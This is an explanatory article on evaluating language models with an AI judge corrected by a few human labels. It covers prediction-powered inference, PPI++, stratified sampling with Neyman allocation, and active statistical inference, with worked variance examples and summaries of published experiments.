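# Choosing which items people label when an AI judge scores the rest

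## How do a few human labels correct an AI judge's scores?

Evaluating a language model usually means estimating an average. A developer collects the model's answers to a set of prompts and wants to know what share of them people would accept as correct, as safe, or as better than a rival's answer. The full set of answers is the pool, and the target is the average human rating over that pool. Having people rate every answer would give the target directly, but careful ratings are slow and expensive, so most evaluators work with a label budget of a few hundred human labels for a pool of thousands.

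An AI judge is a model that grades another model's answers in place of a person. It costs little to run, so it can score every item in the pool, either with a verdict (pass or fail) or with a probability that a person would approve. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses several such pools. In one, 19 question-answering systems each answer the same 1,000 questions, and the goal is to estimate the share of a system's answers that are supported by the evidence it cites. In others, the goal is to estimate how often people prefer one designated response to another. People had already rated every item, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal a few at a time, and check each estimate against the result from the full set of labels.

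### Why the judge's own average is biased

The cheapest estimate is the average judge score. Suppose that 75% of a model's answers are in fact good, and that the judge passes 95% of the good answers and 35% of the bad ones. It will then pass 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 80% of the pool. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general form. If θ is the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails, the judge's average settles at

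$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Scoring more items does not help, because a larger pool only measures the same 80% more precisely. Fiedler concludes that the raw average is unbiased only for a perfect judge. An imperfect judge's average can also be unbiased if its two kinds of mistake cancel, but nobody can tell whether they do without some human labels.

The judge's bias can be large. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that held the answers fixed and changed only the worked examples in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples showed a "yes" verdict, the measured accuracy on one video question-answering benchmark rose by 26.8 points. An equally large majority of "no" examples did not cause a comparable error.

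A high agreement rate between the judge and people does not rule out bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of items can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. At 87% agreement, the judge's average may be off by as much as 13 percentage points.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

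The remedy is to measure the judge's average error on a small random sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current name, usually shortened to PPI. The evaluator runs the judge on all N items, picks n of them by uniform sampling (every item has the same chance, whatever the judge made of it), and buys human labels for those n. With fᵢ for the judge score of item i, Yᵢ for its human label and S for the labeled sample, the estimate is

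$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(f_i - Y_i).$$

The first term is the judge's average score over the pool, and the second is its average error on the labeled items. Averaged over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn, the second term equals the judge's mean error on the whole pool, which is the gap between the first term and the target. The estimate is therefore unbiased, whatever the quality of the judge. A judge that scored items at random would make the estimate noisier but would not bias it.

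The correction is valid only if the judge was not tuned on the labels used to correct it and the labeled items are a random sample of the pool under evaluation. Error rates measured on one model's answers cannot be reused for another's, because they can differ widely. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Fiedler measured the difference between the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that a judge passes. With Mistral Large as the judge, the difference was 38 percentage points for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 9 points for answers by Gemma 3 12B, so a correction learned on Qwen's answers would have been badly wrong for Gemma's.

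Suppose the judge passes 80% of a pool of 10,000 answers. The evaluator draws 500 at random and has people rate them. On these 500, the judge passes 410 (82%) and people pass 385 (77%). The judge's pass rate is 5 points too high, so the PPI estimate for the pool is 80 − 5 = 75%.

The human labels alone would have given 77%. This differs from the PPI estimate because of chance in which answers were sampled. The judge passes 82% of the sampled answers but only 80% of the pool, which suggests that the sample has a slightly higher share of good answers than the pool, and PPI corrects for this.

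### How far off the estimate may be

The evaluator knows the judge's average over the pool exactly, so all the uncertainty is in the 5-point correction. The judge's error on a labeled item is +1 if the judge passed an answer that people rejected, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if they agreed. If 45 of the 500 errors are +1, 20 are −1 and 435 are 0, their mean is 25/500 = 0.05. Their variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 65/500 − 0.05² = 0.1275. For a yes/no judge, the variance is always the disagreement rate minus the squared bias, as the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies.

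An average of 500 random draws has one five-hundredth of the variance of a single draw. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

$$\sqrt{0.1275/500} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. The same calculation for the human labels alone starts from a variance of 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.177 and ends at 1.9 points. Judge errors vary less than the labels themselves, and PPI gains precision for no other reason.

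A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Here it is 75% ± 3.1 points, or about 71.9% to 78.1%, compared with 77% ± 3.7 points from human labels alone. If the evaluator drew many samples of 500 and built an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is called the interval's coverage, and it can be below 95%.

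Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. It equals the variance plus the squared bias, so it can be used to compare biased and unbiased methods. The raw judge average has no sampling variance in a fixed pool, but if the truth is 75%, its squared bias is 0.05² = 0.0025, which is also its MSE. The MSE of the PPI estimate is 0.1275/500 ≈ 0.00026, about a tenth as large.

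These numbers are nearly the same whether the evaluator cares only about these 10,000 answers or treats them as a sample from all the prompts users could send. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) covers both cases. For a fixed pool, the variance is multiplied by 1 − n/N, here 0.95. For the wider population, the variance gains a small term because a different set of prompts could have been sampled. Neither adjustment changes the standard error by as much as a tenth of a point in this example.

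### Giving the judge less weight

PPI can backfire. With a coin-flipping judge, the errors fᵢ − Yᵢ vary more than the labels do, and the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a coefficient λ that sets how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} f_i\right).$$

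This version starts from the human average and moves it according to how the judge scores in the sample differ from those in the pool. At λ = 0 the judge drops out, and at λ = 1 the formula is PPI with its terms rearranged. When the pool is much larger than the sample, the variance is smallest at

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)},$$

the slope of a straight-line regression of human labels on judge scores. In the example the slope is about 0.67. The judge's average in the sample is 2 points above its average in the pool, so PPI++ lowers the human average by 0.67 × 2 ≈ 1.3 points, from 77% to 75.7%. The standard error falls a little further, to 1.5 points.

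The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, which adds error. The PPI++ paper states that its intervals "always improve" on those from human labels alone, but its proof concerns the limit of many labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out the error for finite samples. They found that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the plain human average only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.045 with 500. Almost any useful judge exceeds it at the labeling budgets common in model evaluation, but a mediocre judge may not with only 20 labels.

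The estimators are much older than AI judges. Mozer shows that PPI is the difference estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that PPI++ is their generalized regression estimator. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had already applied the tuned form to machine-written text, using word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE instead of an AI judge. This cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%.

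### What a judge is worth in labels

The label savings factor measures such gains. It is the variance of the plain human average under uniform sampling divided by the method's variance at the same number of labels. A factor of 1.5 means that the method is as precise with 100 labels as the plain average is with 150. In the example, PPI's factor is 0.177/0.1275 ≈ 1.39.

For PPI++ with the best λ and a large pool, the factor depends on a single quantity, the correlation ρ between judge scores and human labels:

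$$\text{label savings factor} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The correlation in the example is 0.61 and its square is about 0.37, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.59. The 500 labels combined with the judge's scores therefore give about the same precision as 800 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator does better with a yes/no judge and uniform sampling, and that the factor cannot exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation.

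Under this formula, a judge with a middling correlation helps little. A correlation of 0.3 gives a factor of 1.10, and 0.5 gives 1.33. Halving the number of labels takes a correlation of 0.71, and a factor of five takes about 0.9. Agreement rates are also a poor guide to how many labels a judge saves. If a model's answers are good 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of them without reading, the judge agrees with people on 82% of items and has no bias. But its scores have zero correlation with the human labels, so they don't reduce the number of labels needed.

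Collecting more judge scores soon stops reducing the number of human labels needed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives a planning rule from the formula: an evaluator who would need n* labels without a judge still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, however many items the judge scores. If n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, that minimum is 60 labels. The evaluator needs 100 human labels with 400 judged items and 65 with 2,000.

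Inconsistent raters also lower the correlation. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to rate the overall quality of summaries, ratings of the same summary varied as much as average ratings varied between summaries. With that much noise, even a metric that tracked the average human rating perfectly would only halve the number of labels needed for the same precision.

Liu and colleagues tested correction on real preference data, using two judges and four targets. They labeled a quarter of each pool, sampling without regard to the judge scores (though within existing groups, such as task categories, where a dataset had them). A fitted correction of the PPI++ kind cut the MSE to between 0.62 and 0.95 times that of the human average alone, which is a label savings factor of roughly 1.06 to 1.6. At the lower end of that range, the savings may not justify setting up the judge.

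### Some labels teach more than others

All of these figures assume uniform sampling, in which people are as likely to label an item the judge almost certainly got right as one where it was guessing. A judge's accuracy usually varies with the type of item. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge that can tell whether an answer about the capital of France is correct but has trouble with an answer about the best way to cook a hamburger. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, where agreement between experts and the AI judge ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 rating dimensions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

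In the example of 10,000 answers, suppose half respond to factual questions on which the judge never errs. Uniform sampling would put about 250 of the 500 labels on that half, and every one would show an error of zero. On the other half, the judge disagrees with people on 26% of items, and its average score is 10 points too high. If the evaluator knew this and used all 500 labels there, the standard error of the PPI estimate would drop from 1.6 points to 1.1, cutting the variance roughly in half at the same labeling cost.

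No evaluator has that kind of knowledge, and one who collected no labels in the factual half would never discover a mistake there. But the evaluator has a judge score for every item before collecting any labels, and can use those scores to sort the pool into groups before sampling or to set each item's chance of being labeled by a person. Either way, the gain depends on how well the scores predict where the judge is wrong.

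## How does grouping items by judge score before sampling help?

Under uniform sampling, it is partly luck how many labels fall on items the judge handles well and how many on items it handles badly. Stratified sampling removes that luck. The evaluator divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of items from each. Survey statisticians have done this since the 1930s, usually with groups such as regions or age bands. With an AI judge, the evaluator can group items by judge score instead. The procedure has five steps:

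1. Score every item with the judge and sort the pool by score.
2. Cut the sorted list into strata, for example ten of equal size.
3. Choose the allocation, which is the number of labels each stratum gets.
4. Draw that many items at random from each stratum and have people label them.
5. Average the human labels within each stratum, then combine these averages, weighting each by the stratum's share of the pool.

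If stratum h holds N_h of the N items, its share is w_h = N_h/N. With Ȳ_h for the average human label in its sample, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{strat}} = \sum_h w_h \bar Y_h .$$

Liu and colleagues call this the stratified human mean. Judge scores determine which items people label but do not appear in the estimate. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because each Ȳ_h comes from a random sample of its own stratum.

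### An illustration with two strata

Suppose the judge is confident about 80% of the items in a pool, and people would approve 98% of those. The judge is unsure about the other 20%, and people would approve half of them. The true approval rate across the pool is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 88.4%. The evaluator can collect 200 labels.

Uniform sampling puts about 40 of the 200 labels on unsure items, but the number varies from sample to sample, typically by about six in either direction. Six extra unsure items lower the sample average by about 1.4 points, because each takes the place of an item that people would almost certainly have approved. A stratified sample with exactly 160 confident and 40 unsure items avoids this error. What remains is the chance variation inside each stratum:

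$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{strat}}) = \sum_h \frac{w_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h},$$

where σ_h² is the variance of the human labels in stratum h and n_h is the number of labels it gets. (If the labels cover a sizeable part of a stratum, its term shrinks by the factor 1 − n_h/N_h.)

Proportional allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, which reduces the formula to the weighted average of the σ_h², divided by n. A yes/no label with approval rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for the confident items and 0.25 for the unsure ones. The formula then gives (0.8 × 0.0196 + 0.2 × 0.25)/n = 0.0657/n, compared with 0.884 × 0.116/n = 0.1025/n for uniform sampling.

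The gap of 0.0369 is the variance of the two stratum averages, 98% and 50%, around the overall 88.4%. Proportional allocation removes exactly this part of the variance. Apart from rounding, it is therefore never worse than uniform sampling in a large pool, and it helps most when approval rates differ widely between strata.

### Moving labels to where people disagree

Proportional allocation still spends 160 of the 200 labels on items that people nearly always approve. One more label in stratum h lowers the variance by about w_h²σ_h²/n_h². As long as this quantity differs between strata, moving a label from the stratum where it is small to the one where it is large is an improvement. The quantities are equal when

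$$n_h = n\,\frac{w_h\sigma_h}{\sum_j w_j\sigma_j}.$$

Neyman allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. In the illustration these products are 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.100, so 200 labels split about 106 to 94. The variance is the square of the products' sum divided by n, or (0.212)²/n = 0.0449/n.

| Design | Labels on confident items | Labels on unsure items | Variance | Standard error with 200 labels | Label savings factor |
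|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | about 160 | about 40 | 0.1025/n | 2.3 points | 1 |
| Proportional allocation | 160 | 40 | 0.0657/n | 1.8 points | 1.56 |
| Neyman allocation | 106 | 94 | 0.0449/n | 1.5 points | 2.28 |

With an uneven allocation, the evaluator needs to weight each group's approval rate by that group's share of all items. If people approve 104 of the 106 confident items and 46 of the 94 unsure ones, the raw approval rate is 150/200 = 75%, but the weighted estimate is 0.8 × 98.1% + 0.2 × 48.9% = 88.3%.

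Neyman allocation improves on proportional allocation only if the standard deviations differ between strata. The reduction in variance, multiplied by n, equals the variance of the σ_h across the pool. For yes/no labels this is often tiny, because √(p(1 − p)) only falls from 0.5 at an approval rate of 50% to 0.4 at 20% or 80%. If every stratum's approval rate lies between 20% and 80%, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by at most slightly more than 1%. Large gains require strata where people almost always agree, as in the illustration.

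Small errors in the allocation raise the variance only slightly. A split of 130 to 70 instead of 106 to 94 raises it by about 7%. Large errors can raise it much more. With only 10 labels on the confident items and 190 on the others, the variance would be 0.26/n, two and a half times that of uniform sampling. Proportional allocation avoids this risk and doesn't require the evaluator to guess the σ_h.

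### Which items belong together

The strata should separate items with different average labels. For image classifiers, *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing the best strata for proportional allocation amounts to k-means clustering, a standard method that forms groups by minimizing squared distances within them. The human labels do not exist yet, so the method clusters predictions of whether the classifier was right, such as the classifier's own confidence.

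The gains depended heavily on the dataset. For one image model, stratification did not reduce the number of labels needed on the DMLab Frames dataset, but reduced it about fivefold on Stanford Cars and about tenfold on CIFAR-10. Fogliato and colleagues attribute large gains to confidence scores that are well calibrated and accurately predict the classifier's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues checked that the gain comes from the scores, not just from dividing the pool. They shuffled the judge scores among the items, rebuilt the ten strata from the shuffled scores, and repeated this 100 times for each pool and judge. The average MSE returned to roughly what it had been without score strata.

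Fisch and colleagues group items into equal-sized bins of judge score, which is simpler than clustering. If a judge gives only a few distinct verdicts, each verdict becomes a stratum. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes equal-sized strata based on the judge's confidence in its verdict instead of the score.

Grouping by score and grouping by confidence can produce very different strata. A judge that gives one answer a 95% chance of approval and another a 5% chance is equally confident about both. Grouping by confidence therefore puts them in the same stratum, although people will probably approve the first and reject the second. Such a stratum does little to make the stratified human mean more precise. Grouping by confidence makes more sense when the estimate also uses the judge scores, because its precision then depends on how much the judge's errors vary. Even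 so, confident approvals and confident rejections produce errors of opposite sign, which is a reason to keep them in separate strata.

### Stratified PPI

Stratified PPI, the method that Fisch and colleagues propose, applies the PPI++ correction separately inside each stratum and adds up the results by stratum size:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h w_h\left[\bar Y_h + \lambda_h\left(\bar f_h^{\,\text{pool}} - \bar f_h^{\,\text{sample}}\right)\right].$$

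The terms in round brackets are the average judge score over all items in stratum h and the average judge score over its labeled items. If every λ_h is zero, the estimate is the stratified mean of the human labels.

The coefficient λ_h sets the judge's weight in one stratum. Its best value is the same regression slope as in PPI++, but computed only from items in that stratum. The judge can then have a weight near one where its scores track human labels closely and near zero where they are noise, whereas PPI++ uses a single compromise weight for the whole pool.

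Fisch and colleagues prove that stratifying never increases the large-sample variance for any fixed coefficient and proportional allocation. The variance stays the same only if the average human label and the average judge score are each the same in every stratum. Strata built from judge scores have different average scores, so in theory stratifying by them always reduces this variance, though the reduction may be very small.

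Allocation follows Neyman's rule with one change. Since the correction removes part of the variation in the labels, the relevant standard deviation is that of Y − λ_h f, the part of the human label that the correction does not explain. Nobody knows it before labeling starts, so Fisch and colleagues treat the judge's probabilities as if they were correct and calculate how much the labels ought to vary. For yes/no labels and a judge that outputs a probability f, the guess is

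$$\hat\sigma_h^2 = \operatorname{mean}_h\big[f(1-f)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_h(f).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about individual items, and the second is the spread of judge scores within the stratum. Their sum is m(1 − m), where m is the stratum's average judge score. A full correction would remove the second term, but that term is close to zero when the stratum covers only a narrow range of scores.

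If the judge's probabilities averaged 0.98 and 0.5 in the two strata of the illustration, this rule would give the 106–94 split before anyone had labeled an item. Wrong probabilities do not bias the estimate, and in large samples the confidence interval stays valid, but they can waste labels. If the probabilities averaged 0.999 on the confident items, those items would get only 40 of the 200 labels, and the variance would be 0.075/n, higher than under proportional allocation.

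### What Fisch and colleagues found

Their simulations show when stratified PPI helps. The true labels are normally distributed, and the pool is split into two equal strata. The judge score is the true label plus a bias and random noise, both of which can differ between the strata. Each simulation uses 10,000 judge scores and computes 90% confidence intervals.

Stratified PPI performed like PPI++ when the judge's bias and noise were the same in both strata. When the biases differed, stratified PPI gave much narrower intervals than PPI++, which was barely better than using human labels alone. For example, if the judge's scores were perfect except for being two standard deviations too high in one stratum and two too low in the other, their squared correlation with human labels over the whole pool would be only 1/5, and PPI++ would get a label savings factor of 1.25. But the error would be constant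 within each stratum, so one label per stratum would be enough to measure it. Stratified PPI also did much better than PPI++ when the noise levels differed, and allocating more labels to the noisier stratum improved it further.

Fisch and colleagues then used three real datasets in which people had already labeled the items, with ten strata and 95% intervals in each:

- Seahorse: 2,727 summaries written by one system, labeled for whether the source document fully supports them. The judge was a language model fine-tuned for the task.
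- AttributedQA: answers from one question-answering system, with 1,000 human labels and 3,000 judge scores. The judge was a model trained to detect whether one text supports another.
- Galaxy: 16,743 telescope images, used to estimate the share of spiral galaxies. An image classifier took the place of the judge.

They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared the average interval width with the average from human labels alone. The table gives the largest reductions in width they report. Because width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, each reduction also implies how many times more labels the human-only method would need to reach the same width.

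| Dataset | Interval narrower with PPI++ | Interval narrower with stratified PPI | Implied label savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | 10% | 20% | from 1.2 to 1.6 |
| AttributedQA | 20% | 30% | from 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Galaxy | 25% | 35% | from 1.8 to 2.4 |

They also report that 300 labels with a judge gave about the same confidence on Seahorse as 600 labels without one. Doubling the number of labels narrows the interval by 29%, so the gain must vary with the label budget.

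Using the judge's probabilities to guess the allocation accounted for about 10 percentage points of the reduction on Galaxy, which would be nearly all of the advantage over PPI++ there, and for less on the two language datasets. In another test, with a prompted chat model as the judge, stratification helped, but the model's uncalibrated confidence made the guessed allocation too aggressive at larger budgets.

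The experiments do not include the stratified human mean, so they do not show how much the correction contributes once the pool is stratified. The improvement over PPI++ could come entirely from better sampling, or partly from the separate coefficients.

### When strata still help after a correction

Stratified PPI uses the judge score first to form the strata and then to correct the estimate, and the gains from these two uses overlap. If the judge's scores in the 80/20 illustration are exactly 0.98 and 0.5, plain PPI with uniform sampling has a variance of 0.0657/n, the same as the stratified human mean with proportional allocation. Both methods remove the part of the label variance that the judge score predicts, so combining them doesn't reduce that part further.

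Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, work out what is left for stratification to do. Their estimator is plain PPI, with a coefficient of one, inside each stratum. Write b_h for the judge's average error in stratum h and b for its average error over the pool. With proportional allocation and a large pool, the variance saved by stratifying is approximately

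$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h w_h\,(b_h - b)^2 .$$

The benefit of stratifying now depends on how much the judge's bias differs between strata. Differences in the human labels no longer matter, because the correction already accounts for those the judge's scores capture. If the judge scored the unsure items 0.8 on average instead of 0.5, its bias would be 0.3 there and zero elsewhere. Plain PPI would then have a variance of 0.0801/n under uniform sampling, and proportional stratification would bring it back to 0.0657/n.

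An uneven allocation can reduce the variance further if the judge's errors vary more in some strata than in others. The theorem has a separate term for this, which is close to zero under proportional allocation. Oversampling a stratum makes its contribution to this term favorable, but leaves fewer labels for the other strata, whose contributions get worse. Mozer and colleagues conclude that this tradeoff limits the gains.

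The simulations covered 810 combinations of bias, noise, judge quality, stratum sizes and label budget, each with four strata. When the bias differed strongly between strata, stratification cut the variance by more than 50–70% at small budgets. When only the noise differed, stratification could cut the variance by 10–30%, but only with the optimal allocation. When the strata had the same bias and noise, stratification didn't help, though it did almost no harm.

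Real judges do tend to have biases that vary with their scores, which strata can exploit. Mozer and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade two collections of student essays that people had already scored. The model's scores were too high throughout, and the error was largest where its scores were highest. In the control group of the smaller collection, from a trial of a literacy program for young children, it overrated essays by 0.46 points in the lowest quarter of its scores and by 1.75 points in the highest. Extreme predictions are usually too extreme, so strata based on the judge score alone will often separate items with different biases.

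For the larger collection, the researchers formed eight strata from the judge score and the length of the essay, and people scored a 30% sample. Human labels alone gave a variance 3.31 times that of having people score every essay. Plain PPI with uniform sampling lowered the ratio to 2.55, and proportional stratification lowered it to 1.93, which is 24% less than plain PPI. In the smaller collection, where the goal was to estimate the effect of the literacy program, proportional stratification cut the variance of plain PPI by 16%.

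The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of stratification, because plain PPI gives too much weight to a judge with this kind of bias. Judge and human scores had a correlation of 0.67 in the larger collection. By the formula for PPI++, tuning the coefficient would have lowered the ratio from 2.55 to about 2.3 without any strata, which is around two fifths of the improvement the paper gets from stratifying.

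Optimal allocation added little on either collection. It lowered the ratio from 1.93 to 1.88 in the larger one and from 2.44 to 2.35 in the smaller one, even though the researchers calculated it from the true error variances, which no evaluator would know in advance. The gain was small because the errors varied by similar amounts in each stratum. Mozer and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation as the default for most uses. This seems right unless the evaluator has good reason to think the judge is nearly perfect on a large part of the pool.

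They also suggest a way to choose between possible divisions into strata before collecting any labels, which is to pick the one whose strata differ most in average judge score. They tested this on about 20–25 candidate divisions per collection. The ranking by this measure agreed almost perfectly with the ranking by actual differences in bias in the smaller collection (rank correlation 0.97) and fairly well in the larger one (0.73).

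### How many strata a small budget can bear

A few strata give most of the benefit. Suppose judge scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the approval rate rises in a straight line with the score. Dividing the pool into H equal strata then removes all but 1/H² of the variance the score can explain. Two strata remove 75% of it, five remove 96% and ten remove 99%.

Liu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they labeled only 5% of each pool. On their 19 question-answering systems, with 50 labels each, two strata cut the MSE of the human average by 16–62%, depending on the system. Going from five strata to ten lowered the MSE for every system, but always by less than 10%. On their eight pairings of a human preference target with a judge, ten strata per group did better than five in four cases and worse in the other four.

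More strata can hurt because every stratum needs labels. One label is enough to estimate a stratum's average, but estimating its variance takes at least two, so H strata need at least 2H labels. Splitting existing groups by score multiplies the number of strata. HelpSteer3, one of the preference datasets, has four task categories, so ten score bins in each make 40 strata. With 100 labels, 30 of these strata got the minimum of two, so the allocation could no longer follow stratum size. Five bins per category gave a lower MSE. With 50 labels, the 40-stratum design was impossible because it needs at least 80.

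Fitting a separate correction coefficient in each stratum takes even more labels. Fifty labels over ten strata leave about five per stratum, and a regression slope fitted to five points is mostly noise. At the 5% budget, Liu and colleagues found that fitting the correction separately in each of the ten strata raised the MSE above that of the stratified human mean on the same strata, by 14–20% on the question-answering systems and by 30–106% on the preference data. Sharing one coefficient across strata was more stable. With fewer than about 100 labels, an evaluator will usually do better with around five strata and either no correction or a single shared coefficient.

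## How does active statistical inference decide which items people label?

The method in *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives each item its own probability of being labeled by a person, which is high where the judge is likely to be wrong and low where it is likely to be right. Stratified sampling, by contrast, treats every item in a stratum alike. If ten equal strata divide a pool of 10,000 answers, the 1,000 answers in a stratum all have the same chance of going to a person, even if the judge is much more reliable on some of them than on others. Narrower strata would separate these answers, but each stratum needs its own labels.

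### Dividing each error by its labeling probability

Write πᵢ for the labeling probability of item i. For every item in the pool, the evaluator flips a weighted coin that comes up heads with probability πᵢ, and sends the item to a person if it does. With ξᵢ = 1 for labeled items and ξᵢ = 0 for the rest, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{active}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + (Y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right].$$

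Every item contributes its judge score to the estimate. A labeled item also contributes a correction, which is the human label minus the judge score, divided by the item's probability of being labeled. If that probability is 0.1, the difference is multiplied by ten, because the item represents about ten similar items, most of them unlabeled.

The estimate is unbiased because ξᵢ averages πᵢ over repeated coin flips, so the probabilities cancel:

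$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_i + (Y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right] = f_i + (Y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i} = Y_i.$$

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor or the probabilities are badly chosen, as long as every probability is known and greater than zero. If an item has no chance of being labeled, any judge error on it stays in the estimate. When every πᵢ equals n/N, the formula reduces to PPI, although the number of labels still varies with the coin flips.

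### The square-root rule

Badly chosen probabilities make the estimate noisier. For a fixed pool, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{active}}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Y_i - f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right).$$

A judge error of 1 adds 1 to the sum if the item's labeling probability is 0.5, and 99 if it is 0.01.

The evaluator cannot know the individual errors in advance. Suppose, though, that they knew uᵢ, the expected squared judge error on an item like i. The best probabilities would then minimize the sum of uᵢ/πᵢ while adding up to the label budget n. This is Neyman allocation again, with every item as its own stratum and judge errors in place of human labels. A little more probability on item i lowers the sum at a rate of uᵢ/πᵢ², and setting these rates equal makes πᵢ proportional to the square root of uᵢ:

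$$\pi_i = n\,\frac{\sqrt{u_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{u_j}}.$$

Because of the square root, if a yes/no judge is four times as likely to be wrong on one item as on another, the first item is only twice as likely to be labeled. If the formula gives some items a probability above 1, the evaluator labels all of them and divides the remaining budget among the others by the same rule.

Under the square-root rule, the sum of uᵢ/πᵢ comes to (Σ√uᵢ)²/n. Under uniform sampling it is NΣuᵢ/n. Writing E for an average over the pool, the variance of the correction therefore falls by a factor of

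$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{u}]\right)^2} = 1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\sqrt{u})}{\left(\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{u}]\right)^2},$$

provided that the labels cover a small part of the pool and no probability reaches 1. If the judge's errors are evenly spread, √u does not vary and the factor is exactly 1. The table shows some values for a yes/no judge that disagrees with people on 20% of items overall, with the errors divided in different ways between two halves of the pool.

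| Error rate on the easier half | Error rate on the harder half | Share of labels for the harder half | Gain over uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 30% | 63% | 1.07 |
| 5% | 35% | 73% | 1.20 |
| 1% | 39% | 86% | 1.52 |
| 0% | 40% | 100% | 2.00 |

When a judge errs three times as often on one half of the pool as on the other, the gain from selective labeling is only 7%. Large gains require a sizeable part of the pool on which the judge is almost never wrong.

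Giving each item its own probability of being labeled also doesn't improve on stratified sampling when the items within each stratum are alike. In the earlier example, the judge is confident about 80% of items and unsure about 20%. If it scores every confident item 0.98 and every unsure item 0.5, the variance is 0.0449/n, the same as for the stratified human mean with Neyman allocation. Active sampling can do better only if the judge's output also separates easier from harder items within the strata.

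### Guessing where the judge is wrong

In practice, an uncertainty score has to replace √u. For numerical ratings, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past items with known labels to predict the size of the first model's error. The two models' training data should not overlap, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. For yes/no labels, they calculate the uncertainty score from the model's probability p as 2·min(p, 1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

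The batch version of the method fixes all the probabilities before anyone labels an item:

1. Run the judge on the whole pool and compute an uncertainty score for each item.
2. Scale the scores so that they add up to the label budget n.
3. Mix the result with uniform sampling, giving each item the probability (1 − τ)πᵢ + τn/N for some τ between 0 and 1.
4. Flip a weighted coin for each item and collect the labels.
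5. Compute the estimate, and obtain its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the N bracketed terms by √N.

The mixing in step 3 protects against uncertainty scores that are wrongly close to zero. With τ = 0.5, no item's probability falls below half the uniform rate, so no single error can count more than twice as much as it would under uniform sampling. An evaluator with suitable past labels can choose the τ that would have given the lowest variance on those labels. Otherwise, Zrnic and Candès suggest a fixed value, and they often use 0.5. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) develops rules that use the data to tune this kind of compromise between uniform and uncertainty-based sampling.

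For yes/no verdicts, mixing has a second benefit. If p is accurate, a verdict is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), and its expected squared error u is the same number. The best labeling probability is proportional to the square root of u, but the uncertainty score above omits the root. When πᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, uᵢ/πᵢ is the same for every item and the sum is the same as under uniform sampling, so shifting labels to doubtful items doesn't reduce it.

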